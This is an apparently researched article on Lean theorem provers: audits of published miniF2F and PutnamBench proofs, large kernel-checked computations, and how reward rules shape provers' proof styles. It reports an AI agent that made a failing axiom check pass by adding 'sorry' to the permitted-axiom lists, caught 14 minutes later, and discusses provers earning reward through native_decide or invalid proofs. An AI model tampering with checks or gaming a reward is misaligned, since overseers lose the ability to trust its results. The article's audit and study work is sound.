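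The correction lowered DeepSeek's validation score from 91.0% to 90.6% but did not affect its headline score of 88.9% on the test set. In the revised paper, the table for the large model shows 17 of 18 problems solved in the category that contains the faulty proof, down from all 18. GasStationManager inferred that the large model had written the proof, even though the paper attributes the trick behind it to the small one.

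Forum participants had also anticipated the audit's main result for DeepSeek. By early May 2025, SafeVerify had accepted every proof, including the one that needed 17.8 GB, except the unfinished one. The audit's perfect score for DeepSeek confirms that earlier result but does not show whether the audit would have caught the faulty file. Lean 4.9 had left the theorem out of that file without giving an error or `sorry` warning, so an audit that checked only for bad axioms could have passed it.

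### Old proofs and new versions of Lean

Yang and colleagues had good reason to match each prover's version of Mathlib. When RexWang reran DeepSeek's solutions in Lean 4.19 instead of 4.9, 73 of them failed, about one in six. Seven passed after RexWang raised Lean's limit on how deeply a computation may nest. Most of the others failed because they cited theorems that Mathlib had since renamed. An auditor who counted every failure in the newer version as an invalid proof would have reported far more of them in DeepSeek's release than the eleven in Kimina's.

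Using the old version also preserves its bugs, including the one that hid the unfinished proof, so auditors still need a separate checker. *SafeVerify* has versions for several Lean releases, including 4.9 for DeepSeek's proofs and 4.15 for Kimina's.

The third release that Yang and colleagues examined, from Goedel-Prover-V2, contained no proofs. The files described as its miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. These files don't show whether the prover solved any problems, so anyone who wants to verify the published score has to run the model again. A program that only counted `sorry` would wrongly report that the prover had failed on every problem.

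### Faulty statements cost more than native evaluation

*ProofGate* also compared each formal problem with its English version, using a language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. It flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's test items as mismatched, or about 33 of the 217, none of which the strict rule had rejected. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found in earlier work. But only the totals agree, and the score could reach the right total while flagging the wrong problems. A similarity score is also poor at detecting small changes that matter in mathematics, such as "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0".

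Human inspection found similar results on harder problems. George Tsoukalas, one of PutnamBench's creators, ran SafeVerify on the large DeepSeek model's 49 PutnamBench proofs in June 2025, and the strict rule rejected none of them. He then read the proofs alongside the English problems and found two formal statements with mistakes that made them much too easy. After he corrected these and DeepSeek tried again, the score fell from 49 to 47.

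Most of the recent large audits examine statements too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, which produced 4,833 findings. A program could certify the fault in 398 of these, for example with a counterexample. *Ground False* examined 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook problems, and found that 104 were false and another 100 were not false but did not match the original problem. A perfect prover could therefore prove at most 263 of the 367, or 72%, unless the checker also accepted disproofs. Correcting a benchmark can raise or lower a prover's score, because false statements reduce the score and overly easy ones increase it.

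### What is known about newer provers

The figure of eleven comes from two 2025 provers on easy competition problems. It counts only successful proofs, so it does not measure how often Kimina tried `native_decide` and failed, or how often the tactic earned a reward during training. The count also depends on which proof the developers chose to release for each problem. If they picked the shortest, `native_decide` could appear more often in the release than among all of Kimina's successful proofs.

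Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a prover from 2026. The closest is *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a note on 823 analysis problems from a collection by Pólya and Szegő. Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a proof that compiled and contained no `sorry` for 97.6% of them. A proof by `native_decide` would meet both conditions, so 97.6% is not a score under the strict rule. The note is mainly about a prover that proves the wrong theorem.

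Some proofs from newer provers are public. Lean's leaderboard for lean-eval links to solutions where they are available, and its top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 problems. But auditing these proofs for native evaluation would reveal little, because Comparator has already rejected any solution that uses it. As more benchmarks enforce the strict rule, their published proofs can show less about how much the rule lowers provers' scores. To measure that effect, a developer would have to release the rejected attempts or run the same prover under both rules. For h1, at least, the near-complete PutnamBench score already shows that the effect was small.

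Some projects now run the axiom check while the proof is still being written. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalized a result from quantum complexity theory. Each time the project compiles, a program compares the axioms behind its main theorems with lists of expected axioms and stops if they differ. The project added this check after an earlier contribution left a placeholder in one of the arguments.

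During one automated repair, an agent made a failing check pass by adding `sorry` to two of the lists of permitted axioms. An audit caught the change 14 minutes later. The project restored the lists and proved the missing lemma, and the altered check never reached the main version of the code. This was the project's only recorded case, but it shows the risk of keeping the list where the prover can edit it. Comparator avoids this by reading the list from a configuration file that the person setting the task controls.

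## Large computations: what it takes to do without compiled code

Small counts like those in Kimina's eleven proofs can usually be proved without native evaluation. Several formalizations from 2026 show how much harder the strict rule is to follow when a theorem depends on millions of calculations. People carried out these projects, using AI tools in most of them. None of the projects involved training a prover, so they show what is possible under each rule but not what a model would learn from it.

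### Three consecutive powerful numbers

The clearest success under the strict rule is *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*. In a powerful number, every prime factor appears at least twice, so 72 = 2³ × 3² is powerful but 12 = 2² × 3 is not. The numbers 8 and 9 are both powerful, and infinitely many such pairs exist. Erdős conjectured in 1976, as did Mollin and Walsh in 1986, that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. The paper proved this for all numbers up to 10^14 in July 2026, when the general conjecture was still open.

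The kernel could not test 10^14 numbers one at a time, so the proof first reduces the search. An even powerful number must be a multiple of 4. If n is even, either n or n + 2 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so they can't both be powerful. Therefore n is odd in any triple n, n + 1, n + 2 of powerful numbers. The proof only needs to find all pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2 and check whether the number between them is powerful.

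The next step is a formula for the odd powerful numbers. Every one of them has the form

$$m = a^2 b^3,$$

where a and b are odd and b is squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. To see why, write m = s²f with f squarefree. If a prime p divides f, it appears in m an odd number of times: once from f and an even number of times from s². Since m is powerful, p must appear at least twice, so p also divides s. This holds for every prime factor of f, so f divides s. Writing s = fc gives m = c²f³. For example, 675 = 15² × 3 becomes 5² × 3³.

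A program can now list the odd powerful numbers below 10^14 directly. For each odd squarefree b up to 46,415 (the cube root of 10^14, rounded down), it runs through the odd values of a that keep a²b³ below the limit. There are only about eight million such numbers.

Seven pairs among them differ by 2. The first is 25 and 27, and the last starts at 99,612,037,019,889. For each pair, the proof gives a prime that divides the middle number exactly once. The number between 25 and 27 is 26 = 2 × 13, so 2 works. For the pair that starts at 130,576,327, the prime is 29. These checks are easy, and almost all the computation goes into proving that there are no other pairs.

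### One certificate out of 3,204

The project divides the range up to 10^14 into 3,204 intervals and proves a small theorem, or certificate, for each. Without its module names, the first one is

```lean
theorem chunk_0000 :
    checkChunkT 1 10310522 2500 bTable1e14 [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

Here `checkChunkT` is a program written in Lean, and the interval runs from 1 to 10,310,522. The table `bTable1e14` lists the possible values of b. The kernel runs the program, which generates the odd powerful numbers in the interval in increasing order, counts them, and looks for neighbours that differ by 2. The program returns `true` only if there are 2,500 numbers and the pairs start at 25 and 70,225. Comparing neighbours is enough because the only number between n and n + 2 is even, so it cannot be in the list.

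A Python program computed the expected values in advance. Nobody has to trust the program, because a wrong value would make the check return `false` and the certificate fail.

The project also proved, with a single proof for all intervals, that a result of `true` means the list contains every pair in the interval. This proof has to rule out missing pairs but not extra ones, since an extra pair would only add one middle number to check. Another theorem shows that the intervals cover every number from 1 to 10^14. Each search runs two numbers past the end of its interval, so it can't miss a pair that crosses a boundary.

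The programs had to be written in a form the kernel could evaluate. Lean's library has a function for whole-number square roots, but it uses well-founded recursion, which the kernel does not unfold here. The project uses its own version, a binary search with a counter that starts at 64 and drops by one at each step. The kernel can evaluate recursion on such a counter, and 64 steps are enough for any number below 2⁶⁴.

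The range was split to limit memory use. A single check of all numbers up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds. At 10⁹, the kernel's memory use went past 1.7 GB and the check never finished, because the kernel keeps the whole expression in memory while evaluating it. Each certificate is therefore checked in a separate process, which frees its memory when it finishes.

The project first proved the conjecture up to 10^12 and measured where the time went. The first interval took 3.8 seconds and the last at least 242, although both contained about 2,500 numbers. Much of the time went into repeatedly testing which values of b were squarefree. For the larger bound, the project had the kernel verify a table of these values once, and every certificate then used it. Rerunning the 320 certificates for 10^12 with a table cut their total time from 57,652 seconds to 2,422.

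| | Up to 10^12, without the table | Up to 10^14, with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 320 | 3,204 |
| Total kernel time | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| Slowest certificate | about 305 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Peak memory per process | 7.9 GB | 6.9 GB |

Thirty hours of processor time is practical for a single research result, and the work can be split across several processes, but it is too much to repeat after every change to the code. The project's automatic tests recheck the general lemmas but rely on stored logs for the certificates, because rerunning the certificates would exceed the free computing allowance. Readers who want the full assurance of the strict rule have to run the certificates themselves.

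Ordinary programs have searched much further. A 2011 search covered everything up to 10^22, though its author never documented the method. The number of odd powerful numbers grows roughly with the square root of the bound, so reaching 10^22 would mean checking 10,000 times as many. At the same speed, the kernel would need about 34 years on one processor core, and longer in practice because larger numbers take more time to handle. The project considers 10^16 plausible, with about ten times the present computation. It did not report how fast the same checks would run with native evaluation, so these figures only compare the kernel with an ordinary program that proves nothing in Lean.

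### A theorem for infinitely many fields

Kimura's *Imaginary Quadratic Fields of Class Number at Most 2000* (2026) solved a much larger problem but put only part of the solution into Lean. If we extend the whole numbers with √−5, factorization stops being unique, because 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number of such a system, called an imaginary quadratic field, measures how badly unique factorization fails. It is 1 when factorization is unique and 2 in this example. Kimura showed that exactly 16,453,493 of these fields have class number at most 2000. Earlier complete lists that didn't assume unproved conjectures stopped at class number 100.

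There are infinitely many imaginary quadratic fields, so no search can examine them all. Each has a discriminant, a negative whole number that identifies it, and Kimura needed a theorem that excludes every field whose discriminant is beyond some size. Kimura started from a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026. It shows that certain functions, one for each field, have no zeros extremely close to 1. If a field had a large discriminant and a small class number, its function would have such a zero.

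OpenAI's theorem did not give a usable number for "extremely close". Kimura, working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, derived one. If q is the size of the discriminant and β is a zero between 0 and 1, then

$$(1-\beta)\log q \ge 0.0005811.$$

Kimura then deduced that a field with class number at most 2000 has a discriminant smaller than 1.61 × 10^15 in absolute value.

The proof of the inequality divides the values of log q up to 10,000 into 313 intervals and handles all larger values with one further argument. Each of these 314 cases reduces to an inequality between specific numbers, some involving exponentials and logarithms. Lean proves each inequality with interval arithmetic, which encloses each quantity between two fractions, and the kernel checks the calculation. Together, the 314 finite calculations cover infinitely many fields. Both bounds passed Comparator with only the three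 standard axioms, and two kernels accepted them.

The remaining search is not in Lean. Kimura used a C program to show that no field with a discriminant between about 1.6 × 10⁹ and 1.65 × 10¹⁵ in absolute value has class number at most 2000, and took the smaller fields from published tables. The program's range contains about 500 trillion fields. The proof about powerful numbers used about 13 milliseconds of kernel time per number, and at that rate 500 trillion fields would take over 200,000 processor-years. A formal version could treat many fields together, as the C program does, but even the C program ran as 188 processes on a 96-core machine. The search would therefore be difficult even with native evaluation, so the strict rule is only part of the reason it is missing from the Lean proof.

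### Counting Latin squares

A Latin square of order 8 is an 8 × 8 grid in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) proves this count in Lean with native evaluation.

Their tool, also called count-catcher, works with a logical formula whose solutions correspond one to one to the objects being counted. The user supplies the formula and proves the correspondence. A separate program then rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" steps that makes the solutions easy to count.

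Take the formula "x or y". The circuit could split it into two cases, "x" and "not x, and y". The first leaves y free, so it has two solutions, and the second has one. The cases can't both hold, so the total is three. In general, let S(u) be the set of variables that occur in part u of the circuit, and c(u) the number of ways to set those variables that make u true. If u is an "and" of parts that share no variables, the counts multiply:

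$$c(u)=\prod_a c(a).$$

If u is an "or" of two parts v and w that cannot both be true, the counts add, with a factor of 2 for each variable that a part leaves free:

$$c(u)=c(v)\,2^{|S(u)|-|S(v)|}+c(w)\,2^{|S(u)|-|S(w)|}.$$

Lean has to confirm from the certificate that the circuit meets these conditions and has exactly the same solutions as the formula. Fichte and Szeider proved in Lean that their checker is sound, but they run it as compiled code, so each use adds a native axiom.

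They divided the order-8 problem by symmetry and then by the contents of three cells, which gave 737 separate counts. The certificates take up 7.9 TB, and the largest is 32.7 GB. Lean took 90 hours to process them all.

Fichte and Szeider tested the kernel on a much smaller problem, counting the ways to cover a 4 × 4 board with dominoes. The kernel took 24 seconds to check one part of the certificate, a logical derivation with 99 steps. Native evaluation took 16 milliseconds, so the kernel was 1,500 times slower. On a 6 × 6 board, which has only 6,728 coverings, the kernel used more than 64 GB of memory. A checker designed for the kernel could narrow the gap, but a certificate of many gigabytes would still be far too large to check this way.

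Mathlib does not allow native evaluation, so the finished theorems can't be added to it as they stand. For large certificates, Lean also reads part of the data through a function that has compiled code but no definition in the logic. Carneiro suggested a rule that would allow native evaluation but restrict code that replaces a definition. A rule like this would probably exclude these theorems too, unless its whitelist included the function.

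Still, a native theorem is much better evidence than a number printed by an ordinary program. In 1939 Norton published a wrong count for Latin squares of order 7, which Sade corrected nine years later. When Fichte and Szeider tested an unverified certificate checker, it reported the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because of a bug that needed only a one-line fix. Their theorem still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, but not on the program that produced the count.

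### Two gaps that look larger than they are

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, a study of a trading card game, involves much smaller computations by comparison. It analyzes which of 14 decks tournament players should choose, given how often each deck beats the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each player picks decks at random with fixed probabilities, and neither player can gain by changing them. A Python program finds candidate probabilities. Lean then only has to check that no single deck does better, which takes a few hundred multiplications with entries from a 14 × 14 table.

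Even so, the kernel stalls or times out on the study's loops, which is why 145 of the 2,627 theorems use native evaluation. Of these, 26 concern equilibria, 94 concern how the popularity of decks changes over time, and the rest concern the win-rate table and how robust the results are. The loops could be rewritten as recursion over lists, but according to the study, this would probably take a lot of work and make checking much slower.

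Li, Foo and colleagues (2026), in *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types*, report that their type checker runs orders of magnitude slower without native evaluation. A type checker looks for certain errors in a program before it runs, and they proved in Lean that theirs is sound. When they apply it to a program with specific types, such as a list of whole numbers, native evaluation takes milliseconds. When they leave the type open, so that the result holds for a list of anything, Lean has to work through the checker symbolically, which takes minutes.

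These two runs prove different theorems. With a specific type, the checker follows a single path, while with an open type Lean must consider every case. Native evaluation can't handle the open version because a compiled program needs actual values. The slower method proves a more general theorem, so the gap does not measure how much the strict rule slows the proof of a given statement. The main results of Li and colleagues satisfy the rule. One of them shows that inserting an item into a red-black tree, a common data structure for fast searching, keeps the tree balanced whatever its height.

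### Ways around native evaluation and their limits

The simplest remedy is to rewrite a function so that the kernel can evaluate it, as the powerful-number project did with square roots. This helps when evaluation gets stuck, as in the card game study, but the kernel still has to do the computation. Compiled code can update data in place and use the processor's arithmetic, while the kernel has to build and compare expressions. If a calculation takes hours as compiled code, a rewrite alone is unlikely to make it feasible in the kernel. A function with no definition in the logic needs one before the kernel can evaluate it.

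A certificate avoids most of the work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, Python can search for equilibrium probabilities, and Lean only has to verify the result. Similarly, naming the prime 2 is enough to show that 26 isn't powerful. Certificates work less well for proving that something does not exist, or that there are exactly N examples, because they often have to account for every branch of the search and can grow as large as those for the Latin squares.

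Splitting a computation solves the memory problem and lets many processors share the work. Each piece must be small enough for the kernel to handle, and a proof must show that the pieces cover every case. The total work stays about the same, or increases if the pieces repeat a step, as they did in the powerful-number project before it used the table. Splitting would also be little help to a prover in training if the server's time limit applies to the whole submission.

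A general lemma can save far more work, because it removes cases without examining them. The formula a²b³ reduced the numbers to check from 10^14 to about eight million. For Latin squares of order 8, Fichte and Szeider fixed the first row and first column, which left 2,119 possible second rows. They proved that second rows with the same cycle structure lead to the same number of squares, so they had to consider only seven of them.

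The card game study also has an example. It models how the share xᵢ of deck i changes over a period Δt, given the deck's success rate fᵢ and the average success rate f̄:

$$x_i' - x_i = x_i\,\Delta t\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Since xᵢ and Δt are positive, the deck's share grows exactly when the deck does better than average, whatever the period's length. The study proves this as a lemma, without native evaluation. Running the model could confirm it only for particular periods, and the study does this for three.

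The difficulty is finding the lemma. Mathematicians have had an exact formula for domino coverings since 1961, and a proof based on it would not need the enormous certificates. Nobody knows a comparably simple formula for Latin squares. For powerful numbers, a strong enough lemma would prove the whole conjecture and make the search up to 10^14 unnecessary.

### Which areas of mathematics bear the cost

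Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, has said that `native_decide` would not help with it because the proof is conceptual. The theorem concerns infinitely many numbers and exponents, and its proof connects different kinds of mathematical object instead of checking cases. The same is true of most theorems in algebra, analysis and topology, so the strict rule hinders work in these subjects very little.

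Doing without compiled code adds the most work in combinatorics and other areas where results depend on exhaustive computation. Such results include exact counts, classifications of finite structures, and SAT-solver proofs that no object of a certain kind exists. Two examples are the proof that multiplying 3 × 3 matrices over F2 takes 23 multiplications and the work on the Morgan-Mullen conjecture. Avoiding compiled code can also add a lot of work for inequalities whose proofs need many numerical certificates, such as the eleven-variable Vasc inequality.

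Some number theory meets the strict rule and some does not, sometimes within one result. Kimura's theorem about infinitely many fields meets it, but the search through the finitely many remaining fields is not in Lean. In software verification, the difficulty lies mainly in checking individual programs with specific inputs or types.

The strict rule only slightly lowers a prover's performance on competition problems, as h1's PutnamBench score showed. It could lower performance much more on open problems in combinatorics, where a long computation may be the only known way to the answer.

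## Observed proof styles: what provers learn when some tactics earn nothing

A rule about axioms changes a prover's habits by changing which of its attempts training reinforces. Suppose a prover samples eight proofs of one statement. Four succeed with `native_decide`, one succeeds with an argument that the kernel checks in full, and three fail. Under the permissive rule five attempts earn reward 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Under the strict rule only one attempt earns it, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as Kim and Yun do, gives these advantages:

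| Attempt | Permissive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Native proof (four) | +0.77 | −0.38 |
| Kernel-checked proof (one) | +0.77 | +2.65 |
| Failed attempt (three) | −1.29 | −0.38 |

The permissive rule gives both kinds of success the same advantage, but it probably doesn't leave the balance between them unchanged. Take a much simplified prover that only chooses among three options: a native proof, a kernel-checked proof and a failing one. It chooses option i with probability pᵢ, which grows with a score θᵢ. If the advantages average zero, as they do here, a training step changes each score in proportion to

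$$\Delta\theta_i \propto p_i A_i.$$

When the native method has probability 4/8 and the kernel-checked method 1/8, the permissive rule raises the native score by 0.39 and the kernel-checked score by 0.10. The native method's lead grows because it appears more often. Under the strict rule, the native score falls by 0.19 and the kernel-checked score rises by 0.33. A real prover writes proofs token by token and carries habits from one problem to another, so these numbers indicate the direction of change but not its speed.

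The strict rule also discards information, because a native proof whose only fault is its use of compiled code gets −0.38, the same as a file full of errors. If the fifth success had been native too, all eight attempts would earn 0 and the prover would learn nothing from the problem.

How often that happens depends on the size of the group. If 2% of attempts at a problem produce a kernel-checked proof, a group of eight contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 24 about 38% of the time. *Kimina-Prover Preview* used groups of eight, while Ji and colleagues used groups of 24. The rule also changes which problems qualify. Ji and colleagues' standard is a success rate between an eighth and a half. The example is too easy under the permissive rule, where five in eight attempts succeed, and just easy enough under the strict one.

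The Kimina team subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. This would give the kernel-checked proof an advantage of +0.375 under the permissive rule and +0.875 under the strict one, while the advantage of the native proofs would fall from +0.375 to −0.125. The team also discarded half of the attempts with negative advantages, so a strict rule would have pushed its model away from native proofs only half as hard on average.

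### From one-line automation to long chains of small steps

Provers relied on powerful tactics well before anyone argued about `native_decide` in training. *Alchemy* (2024) reports that several language models fine-tuned on proofs from LeanDojo, a dataset extracted from Mathlib, together proved 100 of miniF2F's 244 test problems, with an average proof length of 1.38. Most of the proofs used automatic tactics such as `norm_num` (which evaluates numerical expressions), `linarith` (linear inequalities), `omega` (linear arithmetic on whole numbers) and `simp` (simplification with known equations). All four produce proofs that the kernel can check, so neither rule discourages them.

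This works on easy problems but fails on many harder ones. An error analysis in *FormalMATH* (2025) found that provers relied too much on `linarith` and its nonlinear relative `nlinarith`. A typical mistake was to call `nlinarith` on a goal with fractions. The tactic can't clear denominators itself, so it fails unless earlier steps have put the goal into a suitable form.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes differently. In the forum discussion that Jiang started, the mathematician Floris van Doorn quoted part of one of its longest proofs, which runs over about ten pages of the paper. It consists of numbered `have` steps, each of which states an intermediate fact and proves it at once:

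```lean
have h30 : (p : ℤ) = 2 := by omega
-- three more facts, about q, r and the main equation
have h34 : (p : ℤ) = 2 := by omega
```

The fact p = 2 appears three times within twelve steps. Van Doorn joked that the model "has certainly learned how to break proofs into small steps", then called the proofs impressive. He thought some earlier models had learned only "how to provide 2 useful arguments to nlinarith". GPT-f's one-line proof with its list of squares fits that description.

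DeepSeek's model still uses `nlinarith`, but on smaller goals. Deming Xu, another participant, asked it to prove that |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 for every nonzero real x. To prove the intermediate step (x + 1/x)² = (x − 1/x)² + 4, it called `field_simp`, which clears denominators, and `ring`, which does algebra, before `nlinarith`. The provers in *FormalMATH* tended to leave out this preparation.

A simple explanation for the repetition, which nobody has tested, is that the reward doesn't penalize redundant steps unless they make the proof fail or time out. Lean accepts a proof whether it states the same fact once or three times, and the reward is 1 either way. *FormalMATH* lists redundant hypotheses among the common faults of provers in general, so the pattern isn't unique to DeepSeek.

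### Kimina's use of `native_decide`

Kimina also writes proofs with many `have` steps, which the team's *Kimina-Prover Preview* slides describe as a human-like style that emerged in training. But Kimina sometimes finishes a step with `native_decide`, as in the eleven miniF2F proofs that the strict rule rejects. After GasStationManager reported these proofs, Justin Asher, a forum participant, called the tactic "somewhat common" in the Kimina models.

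The contrast with DeepSeek is too large to be luck. Kimina used the tactic in 5.6% of its published test solutions. If DeepSeek had used it at the same rate, independently from proof to proof, the chance of finding none in its 217 test solutions would be

$$\left(\frac{186}{197}\right)^{217} \approx 0.000004.$$

There is little evidence that DeepSeek trained under a ban on `native_decide` and Kimina didn't. DeepSeek's checker seems to have relied on Lean's warning messages, and native evaluation causes none, so the checker would have accepted it. Marco Dos Santos posted the Kimina server's output for one of DeepSeek's faulty proofs. It had one field for errors and two for validity with and without `sorry`, but none for native evaluation. Unless either team added a filter that it hasn't described, both provers could have earned full reward with `native_decide`, though only one used it regularly.

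By December 2025, GasStationManager had listed Aristotle and Claude Opus 4.5, along with Kimina, as models that habitually use the tactic. Claude is a general-purpose model, so a system can pick up the tactic without specialising in Lean proofs.

### Brute force without compiled code

DeepSeek's solution to `mathd_numbertheory_221`, the problem about numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, shows how much computation can remain in a proof that satisfies the strict rule. GasStationManager gave the proof to two language models to review, and their comments describe its outline. It has four intermediate claims:

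1. There are 11 primes from 2 to 31.
2. The square of each of these primes is below 1,000.
3. Each of these squares has exactly three divisors.
4. The set S in the problem has as many elements as there are primes from 2 to 31.

The answer follows from claims 1 and 4. A person would prove claim 4 by pairing each element of S with the prime whose square it is. DeepSeek's proof instead identifies S with the set of numbers from 1 to 999 that have exactly three divisors, then uses a chain of tactics starting with `rfl`, so Lean evidently has to compute the size of that set. The answer doesn't seem to depend on claims 2 and 3.

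Mathlib defines the divisors of n by testing every number from 1 to n. Counting them for every n up to 999 takes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 999 = 499{,}500$$

divisibility tests, which helps explain why the proof was so slow to check. The outline contains the idea that would make almost all of these tests unnecessary, but the proof falls back on brute force where the idea is needed.

Nobody has shown that DeepSeek trained under a ban, so this proof can't show that a ban caused the brute force. It does show that the strict rule permits brute force. In the example with eight attempts, the kernel-checked proof gets +2.65 whether it uses an insight or half a million divisibility tests. A developer who excludes native evaluation could therefore find that the prover does the same computation with `rfl` or `decide` instead. This is an inference from how the reward works, and no published training run confirms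 it.

Time limits restrict this substitution. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds in their training runs. A proof that took minutes would have earned no reward, so the prover would have had to find a faster one. But such a limit also rejects proofs that are slow for other reasons, and it still allows any computation that finishes within 15 seconds.

### Other causes of style

Starting data probably explains more of these habits than any axiom rule does. DeepSeek prepared training examples by having its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 split hard theorems into smaller goals, which a 7-billion-parameter prover then proved one by one. A model that learns from such proofs is likely to write long chains of `have` steps. The Kimina team began with about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If some of them contained `native_decide`, Kimina could have learned the tactic before reinforcement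 learning started. This is a guess, because the team hasn't published how many did, but a later Claude model's use of the tactic makes it more plausible.

Mathlib, which is also part of the starting data, does not allow `native_decide`. A model that learns mainly from Mathlib will therefore rarely see the tactic and rarely sample it, and training can only reinforce what the model samples. Mathlib's ban may thus have kept some provers from using `native_decide` even though their reward function permitted it.

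The training objective can directly affect response length. Kim and Yun average over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a long successful response carries the same total weight as a short one. Ji and colleagues weight every token in the group equally, so a long successful response carries more. They report that responses grew slightly longer during training and link this to the weighting. The responses include the model's reasoning as well as the final proof, so the proofs themselves may not have grown longer.

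Kim and Yun's extra credit for individual tactics might have a similar effect. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets a fixed credit minus the group's average reward. On a hard problem, where the average is close to zero, even a valid but pointless step, such as restating p = 2, could get a positive amount. Kim and Yun do not report that their models padded proofs with such steps, and the method did raise scores. On miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, one of their models went from 56.7% to 59.2%.

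**Settings in the prompt** also affect which proofs earn reward. Ji and colleagues' prompt and DeepSeek's published solutions both contain the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which switches off one of Lean's built-in limits on computation. When David Xu rechecked DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, a proof using `simp` timed out in a file where that line was commented out, and he traced the failure to the missing line. A prover trained with the limit on would have earned nothing for that proof, so training might have favored steps that need less computation.

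The version of Lean also affects which proof habits earn reward, since the problem about three divisors took a lot of computation to check in Lean 4.9 but not in a newer version.

A prover trained with a checker that accepts some invalid proofs won't necessarily learn to write them. Huajian Xin had not seen `apply?`, the search tactic behind DeepSeek's invalid proofs, in the previous model's output. Xin believed both models were trained with the same kind of checker. If so, both could have been rewarded for invalid proofs using `apply?`, but only the newer model learned to write them.

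### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, on the same problems and with the same limits, changing only whether native evaluation earns a reward. No one seems to have published this experiment, or a count of how often a prover uses each tactic before and after such a rule. *Alchemy* includes a distribution of tactics, but its models learned by imitation, with no change of rule. The LongCat team changed what its prover wrote by repairing the reward, but the repair targeted invalid proofs. A prover might respond differently to a ban on a tactic that usually gives correct results.

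The closest comparison of proving with and without forbidden tactics involves no training. In *Ablation and the Meno*, Fan and DeDeo (2026) had an AI agent called Meno prove three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* many times. The theorems were Russell's paradox, the fact that a set has more subsets than elements, and the completeness of the real numbers. Meno ran on Claude models and could use only lemmas from Tao's Lean code up to that point in the book.

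Meno could use any tactic in one condition. In the other, Fan and DeDeo withheld tactics that can introduce `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's three standard axioms. They classified Lean's tactics by the strongest axioms each might introduce, first using general rules and then by running the tactics on six small theorems and printing the axioms. They classified about 14% as able to introduce choice, including `by_contra`, which starts a proof by contradiction. They aimed to make some paths to the axiom harder and don't claim to have closed them all.

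Meno produced 183 proofs, 97 with all tactics and 86 without the withheld ones. Fan and DeDeo then ran each proof through Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token as a list of about 5,000 numbers. They treated proofs with similar lists as similar. On the resulting map, restricted proofs were close to unrestricted ones, and Fan and DeDeo concluded that the ban was not the main influence on a proof's position for these theorems. Tao's proofs were far from all of Meno's.

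One reason they suggest is that the agent's natural proofs often avoided choice already. Something similar may be true of native evaluation in competition problems, since most of Kimina's published proofs and all of DeepSeek's don't use it. Removing a tactic that a prover rarely needs should change little. But the comparison used only a few simple theorems, the agent did not learn from its failures, and the similarity measure might miss a difference that a mathematician would notice. An experiment on exact counts or long case checks, where compiled code saves the most work, could give quite different results.

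In a training experiment, the developer would also have to keep the failed attempts to see whether native proofs were replaced by shorter arguments, by heavy kernel evaluation, or by no proof at all.

### Rewarding style directly

The Kimina team has considered filtering proofs for quality as well as validity. Its slides list, as a future direction, filtering outputs that rely "too heavily on high-level tactics". The slides include no list of these tactics and no threshold for relying on them too heavily. `native_decide` would be an obvious candidate, but so would `nlinarith` and `omega`, whose proofs the kernel checks completely. Filtering out those proofs would have to be justified by readability or by the effect on what the prover learns, since they are already as trustworthy as any others under the strict rule.

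Such a filter might help with harder problems. If a prover earns its rewards on easy problems by calling `nlinarith` at once, it gets little practice in the preparation that harder goals need. The filter could also hurt, because a prover that avoids automation must write out routine algebra, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Ji and colleagues tried rewards that depended on the number of tactics in a proof and on how automated those tactics were, and got no favourable results. That is weak evidence against the Kimina team's plan, since filtering successful proofs is a different intervention.

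An older result is more encouraging about selecting among valid proofs. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) compared training a prover on all the proofs it found with training it only on the minimal ones. In Equations, an environment for proving identities, training on minimal proofs raised the success rate from 40.6% to 78.1%. "Minimal" meant the fewest steps in Equations and the least processor time in Lean. The figures come from environments other than Lean, so it is unclear how much the choice matters there.

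The measure of minimality would affect proof style. Selecting for low processor time should favour a short argument over the half million divisibility tests, if the prover finds both. If the rules permitted native evaluation, the same measure could favour `native_decide` over kernel evaluation, because compiled code is much faster on large computations.

Counting steps has a different weakness. A prover rewarded for few steps could learn to pack several tactic applications into one step without making its proofs any simpler. The search in *Reap* (2026) bases a proof's cost on its number of actions. In Lean, `t <;> s` runs tactic t and then applies s to every goal that t leaves, and the search counts all of this as one action. One proof by the trained prover combines several tactic applications this way, and the paper describes this as a limitation of its cost definition. One example doesn't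 show that the prover learned to pack its proofs.

### Comparing reward designs

A developer can also give native proofs a partial reward, say 0.5, or compute one advantage with full reward for native proofs and another with none, then average the two. The table applies these designs to the original group of eight. Its last column shows what a native proof gets if a fifth native proof replaces the kernel-checked one.

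| Design | Native proof | Kernel-checked proof | Failed attempt | Native proof if all five successes are native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive rule | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Strict rule | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
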